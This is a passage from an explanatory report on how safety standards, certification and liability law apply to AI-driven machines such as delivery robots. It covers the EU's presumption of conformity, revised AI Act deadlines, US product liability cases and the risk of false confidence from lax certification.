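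The law already requires some incident reports. Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) explains that since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has made manufacturers of connected products report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Under this law, a company would have to report an attacker taking control of its delivery robots, but not a robot getting stuck at a missing ramp. IEEE's unfinished P7009.1 is meant to cover interventions when a system behaves anomalously.

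Updates can correct a design, but retraining can also make it worse. ISO and IEC's TR 5469, in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, warns that reinforcing a model with newly observed cases can bias it towards common situations over rare ones. A robot retrained on a year of ordinary street scenes might get better at detecting adults in coats but worse at detecting children in costumes.

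### Presumption of conformity in the European Union

EU product laws usually set general safety requirements and leave the technical detail to standards, which the European Commission asks European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC to write. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, following it gives a presumption of conformity. The manufacturer can cite the standard to show that its product meets the law, and an authority that disagrees has to show that the product falls short.

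The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* restates this limit from Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, saying the presumption applies "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The European Commission (2025) describes the same limit for the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230.

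The AI Act has one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers quality management systems for providers of AI systems. Following the standard supports a presumption about how a company manages its work, but not about whether its robot can reach the kerb. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the other standards requested for high-risk AI were still in development after two missed deadlines.

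A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is listed, which can happen after it is published. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised this presumption for a quality management standard in July, but the standard gained that effect only on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Conforming to IEEE 7009 gives no such presumption because it is not a harmonised European standard.

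Delays to the standards led the EU to postpone its rules for high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates and moves machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules begin for the uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | They begin for AI in certain regulated products; equivalent requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

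Until the Commission lists AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those listed under the AI Act for the same presumption of conformity. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that future machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's duties to manage risk, monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents.

Standards cover older kinds of machinery better. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added dozens of standards to the Machinery Directive's list in September. Four of them cover design principles, obstacle protection, operating zones and verification for partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous farm machinery. None of the additions is for pavement delivery robots. In its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), the Commission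 had asked for standards on autonomous mobile machinery by January 2026.

The Directive's list lapses on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, expects the first list under the new regulation to appear before the end of 2026 and to include the vast majority of the existing standards.

Following a standard can also spare a manufacturer an outside assessment. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that some listed types of machinery need this assessment only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards. Machinery that relies on machine learning for safety functions always needs it. The legal text refers to "self-evolving behaviour", so a manufacturer might argue that a network that stops learning before sale is exempt. Gowling, however, reads the rule as covering any use of machine learning for safety.

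The presumption does not protect a dangerous product. National authorities can act against machinery that complies with the regulation but still presents a risk.

### Liability in the United States

Under US federal law (49 U.S.C. 30103(e)), complying with a federal vehicle safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the law that courts develop case by case. A person injured by a robotaxi that meets every federal standard can still sue and argue that a reasonable design would have prevented the injury. The jury can count compliance in the manufacturer's favour but usually doesn't have to treat it as decisive. Some states give compliance more weight. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the relevant federal safety standard, though the injured person can rebut this.

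The provision does not preserve every lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against a driver who had sued over a 1987 car without an airbag. Regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the lawsuit would have conflicted with that policy. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court allowed a lawsuit over a lap belt that the federal standard permitted, because giving manufacturers a choice of belts was not a significant aim of the regulation. A developer therefore cannot assume that it is protected from lawsuits merely because a federal standard allows its design.

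Section 30103(e) applies only to federal vehicle standards. In an American court, conforming to a voluntary standard such as IEEE 7009 is generally evidence of care, but not proof. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losses in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

Liability alone does little to reduce accidents if nobody knows how to prevent them. McGeorge and Glomsrud recall that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Owners and captains became responsible under new laws but did not know how to stop boilers from bursting, and accident rates stayed high. Losses fell greatly only after engineers understood the causes and authorities enforced standards for building and operating boilers. Better materials may also have helped.

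### The danger of false confidence

Certification may make people less careful. If it leads the robot company to halve injuries per crossing, but the reassured council then permits three times as many crossings, total injuries will rise by 50%.

A certificate can also attract untrustworthy companies. In a 2011 study of online privacy seals, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites certified by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Sites with a seal from the stricter Better Business Bureau programme were slightly more trustworthy than average. Websites are very different from robots, but the contrast suggests that the danger comes from lax certification rather than certification itself.

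Defenders of standards reply that without one, auditors have nothing to audit against. Investigators could expose the cheating at Daihatsu because written procedures specified how engineers should run each test. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation ANEC praises EN 18286 for turning legal requirements into processes that people can verify. ANEC helped write the standard, so it is not neutral, but people can verify compliance with any requirement that leaves a record.

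Critics argue that a voluntary standard is a poor substitute for law. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker and does not brake. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article argues that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee, and a manufacturer can decline to follow a voluntary standard. But the example leaves out a requirement in the Machinery Regulation, which will make machines with self-evolving control systems record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. As with the rule on outside assessment, it is unclear whether this requirement covers a forklift whose network no longer learns.

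The reply about auditing justifies having a standard, but not a certificate that gives only the standard's number. A certifier could reduce false confidence by printing the conditions of the guarantee on the certificate. If the certificate lists "20 mph roads, no ice", the council has grounds to refuse the company's request to run its robots across a 40 mph road in January.
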